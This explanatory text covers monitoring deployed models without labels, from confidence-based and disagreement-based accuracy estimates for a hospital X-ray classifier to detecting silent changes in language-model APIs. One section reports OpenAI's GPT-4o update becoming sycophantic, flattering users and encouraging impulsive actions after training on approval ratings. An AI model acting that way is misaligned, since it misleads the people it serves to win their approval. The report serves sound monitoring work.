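Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of labels as an open problem. One option they discuss is a substitute label that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. The labels would arrive 60 days earlier, but a model could become worse at predicting later readmissions without any change in its 30-day score.

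## Estimating a decline in accuracy without labels

When true labels are late or too expensive, a hospital can try to estimate its classifier's accuracy from the images and predictions alone. The aim is to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. A test on the inputs cannot tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, because it responds just as strongly to a new scanner that changes every image but none of the classifier's predictions.

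### Why an estimate needs assumptions

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can estimate accuracy without labels under every kind of shift. Suppose the hospital knows the joint distribution of images and diagnoses from before release, P_ref(X, Y), and the exact distribution of its current images, P_cur(X). It can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if these two distributions, together with its assumptions about the shift, allow only one possible P_cur(Y | X), the current chance of pneumonia given the image. Collecting more unlabeled X-rays does not help, because the proof already assumes that the hospital knows the distribution of current images exactly.

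The revised disease definition shows why, because it lowers accuracy without changing any image.

Ruling out a change of this kind is still not enough to estimate accuracy, because covariate shift and label shift can produce the same images but different accuracies. Garg and colleagues show this with two overlapping bell curves. For a simpler example, suppose each X-ray shows either a hazy patch or no patch, and the classifier flags every patch. The number of X-rays with a patch rises from 180 to 340 per 1,000.

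| | Before | Now, under label shift | Now, under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 270 | 170 |
| Ill but not flagged | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 70 | 170 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 810 | 630 | 652 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 82% |

The hospital would see 340 patches under either label shift or covariate shift. Under label shift, an epidemic has tripled the number of ill patients, and the classifier is as accurate as before. Under covariate shift, half of the patients with a patch still have pneumonia, so the extra patches lead to many more false alarms.

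Importance weighting, a standard method for covariate shift, also produces the last column. It weights each labelled reference case by P_cur(x)/P_ref(x). Each patch counts 340/180 = 1.89 times and each clear image 660/820 = 0.80 times, so the 90 false alarms become 170 and the 10 missed cases become 8. In an epidemic, this method would estimate a decline of 8 percentage points that had not happened.

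Other researchers look for weaker assumptions that still give a single answer. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes "sparse joint shift", in which the label and a few of the inputs may change together, and develops an estimation method for it called SEES. For linear models and shifts in only a few inputs, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports a detection power of 0.85 for its own method, against about 0.14 for others, including two versions of SEES. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), which attributes estimated losses to particular inputs, also treats additional constraints as unavoidable.

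### Averaging the classifier's confidence

The simplest estimate uses the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. If the classifier is calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. The table shows five predictions. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which a new scanner has made the classifier overconfident.

| X-ray | Confidence | Chance of being right, if calibrated | Chance of being right, new scanner |
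|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 85% | 85% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 63% |

The estimate is 80% in both cases, because it uses only the second column. With the new scanner it is 17 points too high.

Garg and colleagues note that networks calibrated on their original data are rarely calibrated on new kinds of data. Calibration also declined in the clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed, so the systems' average confidence would have become a less reliable estimate of accuracy as they got worse.

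Garg and colleagues propose a variant, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It uses labelled data from before release to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers below it equals the error rate. After release, the share of answers below that threshold is the estimated error rate. Suppose the classifier got 100 of 1,000 validation X-rays wrong, and exactly 100 of its answers had a confidence below 72%. If 180 of the next 1,000 answers fall below 72%, ATC estimates an accuracy of 82%.

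ATC only requires the number of answers below the threshold to stay equal to the number of wrong answers after the shift. The 100 answers below the threshold need not be the 100 wrong ones. In experiments on images and text, with shifts such as corrupted photographs and unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But a real shift may change the correct threshold, and finding the new one would take labels. ATC would also miss the fault in the table above, because the scanner doesn't change any of the confidences, so the share below t stays the same.

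Some earlier methods instead measure how far the new inputs lie from the old ones and convert that distance into an estimate of accuracy. Learning the conversion requires labelled data from several shifted populations. Garg and colleagues criticise these methods because the relationship between distance and accuracy can vary with the kind of shift, and report a real-world case in which the conversion failed. A hospital that learned the conversion from three scanner changes could not assume that it would hold for an epidemic.

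### Looking for disagreement between models

Another approach is to compare the deployed model with others that do equally well on familiar data. If the models agree on new cases, the training data probably determined their answers. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and it may be the deployed model.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduced Detectron, which looks for such disagreement deliberately. For each batch of new inputs, it trains another classifier to match the deployed one on the training data while disagreeing with it as often as possible on the batch. It then checks whether the disagreement is larger than on a batch of familiar inputs. The hospital has to keep the training data available and train a model for every batch.

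*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements with a three-stage method called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M).

The first stage trains the model with a Bayesian last layer. An ordinary last layer gives each class a single score, such as 4 for "no pneumonia". The Bayesian layer gives each class a bell curve of possible scores, for example one centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises

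E[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where z is a set of class scores drawn from the bell curves q(z | x), and p(y | z) is the softmax probability of the correct class y. The first term rewards a high probability for that class. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises bell curves that differ greatly from a standard one centred on 0. To make a prediction, the model averages the softmax probabilities over many draws and picks the most probable class.

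The second stage measures how much disagreement is normal. It takes m familiar inputs that the model has not trained on and makes K draws. In each draw, it samples class scores for every input, converts them to probabilities and picks a class at random according to those probabilities. The disagreement rate of draw k is the share of inputs for which the sampled class ŷ differs from the model's usual answer ȳ:

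d_k = (1/m) Σ_i 1{ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i}

D3M keeps only the highest of the K rates, φ = max_k d_k. It repeats the calculation on many samples of m familiar inputs to find the normal range of φ. Nguyen and colleagues used 5,000 draws and 1,000 samples.

In the third stage, D3M calculates φ for m new, unlabelled inputs. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the (1 − α) quantile of the familiar values, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. Suppose m is 50, α is 10%, and the highest disagreement was below 15 of the 50 X-rays in 900 of the 1,000 familiar samples. If the highest disagreement on 50 new X-rays is 19, the hospital gets an alarm. This stage requires only the model and the 1,000 stored values.

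The disagreement that D3M measures depends largely on the model's confidence. If the model gives its answer a probability of 80%, about one draw in five will pick another class, so a batch has high disagreement mainly when the model is unsure about many of its answers. D3M does not need calibrated probabilities, because it compares new disagreement with normal disagreement. But if the classifier is confidently wrong about images from a new scanner, nearly all the draws will match its answers and D3M will not raise an alert.

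### What the tests of D3M found

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, and the test images came from a hospital that was not in the training data and stained its slides differently. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of pictures collected to resemble CIFAR-10, but many models do slightly worse on the newer set. For heart disease, the training data came from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, and the test data came from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach.

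The table gives the share of 50-case samples in which each method raised an alarm at a 10% significance level. Black-box shift detection compares the classifier's predictions in the two populations. The last method trains a separate classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and checks whether that classifier does better than chance.

| Method | Camelyon17 | CIFAR-10.1 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
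| D3M | 99% | 74% | 69% |
| Detectron | 96% | 83% | 82% |
| Black-box shift detection | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| Classifier for old and new inputs | 59% | 4% | 98% |

On CIFAR-10.1, black-box shift detection raised alarms only slightly more often than the 10% expected by chance. D3M and Detectron did far better, although the images in CIFAR-10.1 look much like those in CIFAR-10. The heart-disease shift was easiest to detect from the inputs alone.

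D3M's detection rate on heart disease also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. The average fell from 38% with 10 patients to 25% with 20, though more data should make detection easier. It reached 99% with 200 patients. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than the other methods and sensitive to its settings.

Two choices make D3M's figures optimistic. The researchers left out runs in which it raised false alarms on 10% or more of familiar samples, and trained new versions until they had ten that passed. A hospital could apply the same check before release. But the researchers also picked the settings that gave the highest detection rate on the shift being tested, which a hospital couldn't do because it has no examples of a shift that hasn't happened yet.

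These three datasets cannot show whether D3M raises no alarm when a shift is harmless. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained it on older records and tested it on records from successive half-years up to 2021. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance clearly fell, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the change.

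The hospital records are the most relevant evidence for a monitor that must ignore harmless drift, but they cover only one prediction task and one slow drift. D3M also tests each batch separately, so its false alarms accumulate. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day and tests each batch of 50 at the 10% significance level would get a false alarm about every five days, even with no shift. Testing batches of 200 at the 5% level would reduce that to about one every 40 days.

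### More disagreement need not mean more errors

Nguyen and colleagues also prove limits on false alarms and missed shifts. The proofs apply to an idealised version of D3M that searches all models with a low error rate on familiar data for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. They assume that the correct answer for any input stays the same, so they do not cover concept drift.

The proofs also use a special definition of harm. A shift counts as harmful if some equally good model disagrees with the deployed one more often than before. A lemma is supposed to connect this with a real fall in accuracy. It requires the rate of disagreement to rise by at least

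2(κ + ε)

where ε is a limit on the models' error rate, and κ is an upper limit on how much the shift can change the probability of any set of inputs. This condition cannot be met. The inputs on which two models disagree are themselves a set of inputs, so their probability can rise by at most κ, which is always less than 2(κ + ε) if there is any shift.

The lemma still holds in the other direction. If accuracy falls without concept drift, and a model of the same type could give all the correct answers, then some equally good model must disagree more. But more disagreement does not establish that accuracy has fallen. Nguyen and colleagues observe that for very flexible models, most shifts count as harmful under their definition. Neural networks are usually this flexible, so the proven limit on false alarms may cover few of the harmless shifts a hospital would meet.

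The idealised method can also miss a harmful shift, no matter how many cases it is given. This happens when the equally good models disagree with the deployed model as much on familiar data as on the new data. The usual cause is that the deployed model is poorly trained, and the remedy is a more accurate model.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a method like Detectron can raise false alarms. In its example, the deployed classifier is always right, even on new cases from a region with no training data. Another classifier fits the training data equally well but draws its boundary differently in that region. The two disagree there, so the method raises an alarm although the deployed classifier has made no mistakes.

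Detectron was also tested on health-survey data, in streams whose first 1,300 cases contained no shift. Before the shifts began, it raised a false alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests with batches of 100 cases, and in 1,493 with batches of 1,000. After they began, it detected 98% of the harmful shifts with 3,000 cases or more, but about 60% of its alarms were false.

These results are a reason for caution, but they may not be typical of Detectron. Amoukou and colleagues were comparing it with their own method. The false-alarm rate of 66% also suggests that something in this set-up did not suit Detectron, because a significance test should rarely raise alarms when nothing has changed.

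### Predicting which answers are wrong

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for a harmful rise in errors remains valid when someone checks it after every case, but it needs true labels. Amoukou and colleagues build on this test by replacing the true errors with estimates from a second model. This second model is trained on labelled past cases and estimates the monitored model's error from the input alone.

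Estimating the classifier's errors can be easier than making the diagnosis. If the classifier does badly on patients with pacemakers, the second model only has to recognise pacemakers to predict those errors. Even so, its estimates are usually poor, so averaging them would give a poor estimate of the error rate. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use them only to select the cases most likely to have a large error.

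The monitor uses two thresholds, one for a large true error and one for a large estimated error, and selects the cases whose estimated error is above the second. Both thresholds are set on labelled past cases. The chosen pair is the one that catches the most large true errors while fewer than 20% of the selected cases are wrongly selected, meaning that their true error is small. After deployment, the monitor counts the selected cases and subtracts the share that was wrongly selected in the past.

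Suppose that 55 of 1,000 past X-rays had a large error. The second model selected 50 X-rays, including 41 of those 55, so it wrongly selected 9, or 0.9% of the 1,000. If it later selects 9% of new X-rays, the estimated share with a large error is at least 9% − 0.9% = 8.1%. The stricter version of the test compares this 8.1% with the 5.5% of past X-rays that had a large error. The more sensitive version compares it with the 4.1% that had a large error and were selected. Both raise an alarm only if the difference exceeds the margins for chance and the tolerated rise.

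The limit on false alarms holds if the share of wrongly selected cases does not increase after release. In the researchers' experiments, this was true only about half the time. In the other half, the increase was often below 1 percentage point, which they consider negligible. In the example, however, an increase of 1 point would more than double the original 0.9%, and with enough data the test would treat it as a rise in errors. A hospital could guard against this by setting the tolerance above 1 point.

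The main experiment used four tabular datasets and more than 7,000 simulated shifts. The researchers removed part of a subgroup from the training data so that the model would do badly on it, then gradually reintroduced the subgroup. The more sensitive version of the monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that averaged the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not fully comparable, because the researchers decided which shifts were harmful separately for each version, by running the same version with true errors. By that standard, 2,971 shifts were harmful for the first version and 1,218 for the second.

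A more realistic test used US census data. The researchers trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The monitor detected 48% of the shifts that raised the error rate, on average about 430 cases after the shift began, and fewer than 2% of its alarms were false. At 100 cases a day, that delay would be just over four days, compared with months for a hospital waiting for labels. But because the monitor missed about half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model still works.

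The second model can recognise only the kinds of mistake that appear in its training data. In one experiment, an image classifier did badly on blond men, and the monitor responded soon after they became more common. The second model's labelled training data already included blond men. If a hospital began to treat children after years of treating only adults, its second model would have no past mistakes on children to learn from.

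### Reproducing the shift on old cases

Leest and colleagues propose counterfactual model testing, which uses labelled cases from an earlier period. They alter the cases to reproduce what has changed since, run the model on them and compare its answers with the known labels.

The right fix depends on whether the population or the data pipeline has changed. Leest and colleagues illustrate this with a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Customers who use the service less are more likely to leave. But if a join (a step that combines two tables) fails, active customers can appear to have no activity, even though they are no more likely to leave than before.

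The researchers simulated each change and compared two existing methods, each of which assumes one kind of cause. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport assumes that only the recorded values have changed, so it pairs new cases with labelled old ones and reuses the old labels. The table gives the average error of the estimated F1 score, in percentage points.

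| What changed | Assuming no decline | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| A join failed for half the customers | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was right. When it was wrong, the estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

Counterfactual testing reproduces a pipeline fault and a population shift together. If the pipeline's records show that age is now missing for 60% of customers, the test deletes age from 60% of old cases and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then uses importance weighting to match the current population, using only variables the fault has not affected. For the X-ray classifier, a hospital might apply a faulty contrast setting to last year's labelled images and give more weight to those of older patients.

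Running the estimator again with one fault repaired gives an estimate of how much performance the repair would recover. In one week of the cancellation example, a join failed for many customers, but repairing it would have recovered little performance. A change in how the system recorded payment types had a larger effect.

The method requires pipeline records that identify each fault, and old cases that cover the current population. It also assumes that customers who match on the weighting variables are otherwise the same as before and just as likely to leave. In most of the experiments, the faults were known by design, because the researchers introduced them and supplied that information to the method.

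Under those conditions, the method usually gave the best estimates. On twelve datasets with missing values, its estimate of accuracy was off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no decline. For the music service, the errors were 3.0, 4.9 and 13.5 points. For loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no decline gave a better estimate of F1. When the researchers introduced four faults at once, the estimates became worse with each fault they left unidentified.

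The test failed most clearly in a simulation of twelve weeks at the music service, where labels took 37 days to arrive. It did not detect a sharp fall in the model's performance in week 8. The share of customers who cancelled had nearly doubled since the week before, and performance would have fallen even without the simulated faults. Leest and colleagues could not establish the cause. They used only tabular data, so the method's performance on images is unknown.

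### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs in use | What it assumes | Can it detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model's probabilities | Confidence stays calibrated | No, confidence stays the same |
| ATC | The model's probabilities and a stored threshold | The share of answers below the threshold still equals the error rate | No, confidence stays the same |
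| Detectron | The training data and a newly trained model for each batch | Correct answers stay the same, and disagreement indicates errors | No, disagreement stays the same |
| D3M | A model with a Bayesian last layer and stored disagreement rates | The same as Detectron | No, disagreement stays the same |
| Sequential detection without labels | A second model that estimates errors | The share of wrongly selected cases does not rise | No, estimated errors stay the same |
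| Counterfactual testing | Labelled old cases and records of pipeline faults | The old labels still apply to similar cases | No, it uses the old labels |

A hospital that bought its classifier may only be able to use the first two methods and sequential detection, because it probably cannot replace the last layer and may not have the training data. Sequential detection works with any classifier, but someone has to train the second model on labelled cases from that hospital.

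A small random sample of true labels can test whether an estimate's assumptions still hold. Suppose ATC estimates accuracy at 90%, but doctors label 250 recent X-rays and find that the classifier got only 85% of them right. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance, so the hospital should stop trusting the estimate and look for a cause that isn't visible in the images, such as a revised definition of pneumonia. Prediction-powered monitoring repeats this comparison in every period, using a few true labels to correct a label-free estimate.

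## Monitoring language models in use

In the examples so far, the monitored model was a classifier that chose from a fixed list of answers and was not altered after release. A large language model writes free text in reply to a written request, called a prompt, and its provider can change it at any time. Suppose the hospital uses one to turn each radiologist's report into a short letter for the patient. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the hospital's software sends it prompts through an application programming interface (API).

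### What the hospital no longer knows

An OOD detector compares an input with the training distribution or a sample from it, but providers of large language models rarely publish their training data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of direct visibility into a model's data and components as a gap in current monitoring. Publishing the training data would help less than it seems, because they usually cover so much of the public internet that almost any radiology report would resemble something in them.

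The hospital can use its own past prompts as reference data instead. A two-sample test comparing this month's radiology reports with last year's could detect a change in what the hospital sends the model. It could not show that the new reports differ from the model's training data, which may include thousands of reports about a disease the hospital has never treated.

Free text also has no single true label. Two letters can both be correct even if every sentence differs, and adding the word "no" can reverse a diagnosis. The hospital therefore has to define errors, such as omitted or invented findings, before it can count them.

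Finally, the model can change while the prompts stay the same. Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift don't cover this, because all three are changes in the data. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists many possible causes. For example, a provider may train the model further, store its weights at lower precision to save money, move it to other hardware, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. Providers typically offer fixed versions of their models, but users have no practical way to verify that a version stays the same.

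Because a language model can change while in use, it is useful for the hospital to test it with the same prompts every day. The inputs stay fixed, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the provider's side.

Single answers still vary by chance, because a language model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Those probabilities also fluctuate slightly between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the probabilities depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time, and that successive requests may go to different hardware.

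### Three faults in serving Claude

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. The faults made some answers worse in August and early September 2025, and users noticed the decline before Anthropic's own tests detected it.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

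The second fault began on 25 August. A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third fault began on 25 or 26 August, when Anthropic deployed a change to the code that selects tokens. The new code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, and this bug could remove the most probable token from the choices.

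Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures and spot checks by engineers, and releases them to a small group first. The company says these evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

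Anthropic learned of the problem from users' complaints, which began in early August. At first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. It deployed the fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. It reversed the change that caused the stray characters after 8 days. The compiler bug lasted 9 or 10 days on one model and until 12 September on another.

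In its early weeks, the first fault would barely have changed an average over all requests. Suppose 92% of answers normally pass a test, but only 50% of those from the wrong servers do. The overall pass rate then falls by 0.3 percentage points when 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, and by 6.7 points when 16% do.

The decline was much larger than average for some users, because once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The others saw normal performance, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

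### Faults in the product around the model

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected.

| Change | Start | Reversal or fix | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
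| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic's tests had detected the effect of the first change. Medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company considered this a good trade until users objected.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff did not catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company.

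The instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction.

A customer who tested Claude through the API would have found none of these faults. Detecting them requires sending test prompts through the same product and settings that people use. Finding the deleted reasoning fault would have required a long test conversation with an hour's pause in the middle.

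### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's tests of the update on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the update because of the users' response.

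The release began on 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, four days after the release began.

The A/B test failed because it measured approval, which sycophancy can increase. OpenAI believes the update's training had the same weakness, because it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. A hospital that judged its letters by patients' ratings could make a similar mistake, since patients may prefer a letter that plays down a worrying finding to an accurate one.

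OpenAI noticed this problem much sooner than Anthropic noticed the misdirected requests. One likely reason is that the update changed the model for all ChatGPT users at once, and OpenAI knew when the update was released and was watching for its effects.

### Complaints without one large cause

Complaints about a model can increase even when the model has not changed. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, after public complaints increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. The team's own use of Codex and its main product statistics had given no immediate evidence of a decline.

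The team tested successive versions of the program and two months of changes to its prompts, and found no decline from either. It did find several smaller problems. Results were slightly worse on some older hardware, and a bug that could switch the language mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more text, and a growing share of sessions used this feature.

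People had also begun to connect Codex to more external tools, and the team advises simpler set-ups. Part of the apparent decline may therefore have come from a change in how people used the model. Like the accounts of the other incidents, this conclusion rests on the company's own data, and outsiders cannot check it.

### Testing with a fixed set of prompts

The hospital can look for a decline itself by sending the model the same prompts every day. It might take 200 old radiology reports, write down what a correct letter for each must contain, and count how many of the new letters pass. If 92% usually pass, the standard error of one day's result is at most

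√(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 1.9 percentage points

A 2-point fall is about as large as one day's chance variation. Based on the run lengths calculated earlier, a three-sigma chart would take about 44 days on average to detect it, and a CUSUM chart about 10.

The standard error is often smaller than 1.9 points because the prompts never change. Suppose the model always passes on 176 of them, always fails on 8 and passes half the time on the other 16. The average is still 92%, but only 16 results vary, so the standard error falls to 1.0 point. The same CUSUM chart, rescaled to that error, would detect a 2-point fall in about 4 days. Sending every prompt four times a day would halve the standard error again, at four times the cost.

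The results apply only to those 200 prompts, however often the hospital repeats them. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short caused no decline in one set of evaluations but caused one in a broader set.

A fixed set also cannot detect a change in what users ask. If the hospital opens a children's ward and the model writes poor letters about children, the pass rate on the 200 old reports stays at 92%. The hospital also needs to grade a random sample of current letters to find this problem. If both pass rates fall, the provider has probably changed something. If only the pass rate on current letters falls, either the radiology reports have changed or the fixed prompts do not trigger the fault, as with the bug that appeared after an idle hour.

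### Detecting silent changes behind an API

Grading answers is expensive, and a pass rate discards most of the information in them. Model equality testing avoids grading and tests only whether two APIs, or one API at two times, give the same answers with the same probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues compared an existing method of this kind with a cheaper one of their own.

The existing method, by Gao and colleagues, sends 25 prompts and collects 50-token answers. It compares the old and new answers using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measuring the similarity of two texts by how many positions their tokens differ in.

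Chauvin and colleagues' method, log-probability tracking, needs only the prompt "x" and one token of output. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. The method averages these values for each token over several requests. If ā_i is the average for token i in the old sample, b̄_i the average in the new one and n the number of tokens, the difference between the samples is

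S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

Suppose two tokens had average log probabilities of −0.20 and −1.80 last month and have −0.26 and −1.60 now. The absolute differences are 0.06 and 0.20, so S, their average, is 0.13. Randomly dividing the pooled requests, as in the MMD test, then shows whether chance could explain a difference this large.

To compare the methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five language models by training them a little more, adding noise to their parameters or deleting some of the parameters. A third method measured accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. In the table, AUROC is the probability that an altered model produces a larger difference than an unaltered one.

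| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 92% | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 88% | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 67% | $146 |

The price difference is clearer than the difference in accuracy, because the 95% confidence intervals for log-probability tracking (86% to 96%) and the algebra questions (80% to 94%) overlap. The accuracy gap was wider for small changes. Log-probability tracking reached an AUROC of 90% when the researchers deleted about one in 1,000 parameters, whereas the algebra questions reached it only when they deleted one in 16, and Gao and colleagues' method only when they deleted half. All three methods had difficulty detecting a form of extra training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

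The prices appear to cover one answer to each prompt per hour. The tests used ten answers from each period, so a user on that schedule would wait ten hours to collect a new sample.

Chauvin and colleagues also sampled 189 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers, every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 years of combined tracking, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year.

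Many APIs do not return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, only 23% of reachable endpoints did. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that uses only the output tokens. It relies on prompts they call border inputs, for which the two most likely first tokens of the answer are almost equally probable.

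The test sets the temperature as low as the API permits. The model divides each token's score by the temperature before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies small differences between scores.

Suppose two tokens score 5.00 and all others score far less, so the model chooses each of the two half the time. A slight change in the model raises one score to 5.02. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 50.5% and 49.5%, a difference that would take tens of thousands of answers to detect. At 0.01, they become 88% and 12%. With an ordinary prompt, the top token might lead by a full point. A low temperature would then give practically the same token every time, both before and after the change, so the test would not detect the change.

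Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services they tested. They later send the border inputs again and compare the answers to check for a change. They report that the method is about as accurate as the best methods that use log probabilities and costs one-thirtieth as much as other methods that use only the text. Their theory assumes exact ties and independent answers, which real services only approximate.

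Like a two-sample test on inputs, these methods detect harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A move to new hardware could raise an alarm without making any letter worse, and so could a change that improves the letters. The hospital could run the cheap test every hour, with a threshold suited to repeated testing, and grade the outputs for its 200 prompts when an alarm sounds.

The same methods can miss faults that affect few requests. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, a random sample of ten requests would have had an 8% chance of including at least one misrouted request.

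### Using a second model as judge

Staff are unlikely to have time to grade 200 letters every day, so the hospital can have another language model grade them. This model receives the radiology report, the letter and a list of criteria, and outputs whether the letter passes. The grading model makes mistakes, and its provider can change it too.

Let q be the share of letters that are really good, a the share of good letters that the judge passes and b the share of bad letters that it passes. The measured pass rate is

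qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose 92% of letters are good, and the judge passes 97% of good letters and 30% of bad ones. The measured pass rate is 91.6%. An update then makes the judge stricter, so it passes 94% of good letters and 20% of bad ones. The measured rate falls to 88.1%, although the letters are as good as before. With the old judge, the same result would have meant that the share of good letters had fallen from 92% to about 87%. An update that made the judge more lenient could hide a real decline.

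During its investigation of Claude Code, Anthropic gave two versions of Claude, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the faulty code and the surrounding files to review. Only Opus 4.7 found the bug. A team that counted bugs with an automated reviewer would have seen the count rise after switching from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, even if its programmers were no more careless than before.

The hospital can separate the two causes by storing a set of old letters and having the judge grade them again from time to time. The letters don't change, so a lasting change in their grades must come from the judge. If the judge passed 183 of 200 stored letters last month and passes 176 of the same letters now, it has probably become stricter, unless its results normally vary that much between gradings. Regrading can show that the judge has changed, but not whether the old or new grades are right. To find that out, the hospital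 needs people to grade a random sample of current letters. It can then use their grades to correct the judge's errors with Zhang and colleagues' method.

### What NIST found

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring from the workshops and papers. The categories apply mainly to systems that generate text or other content.

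| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

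Declines in performance fall mainly under functionality, although one incident can belong to several categories. Anthropic's misdirected requests, for example, were an operational fault that made the model's answers worse.

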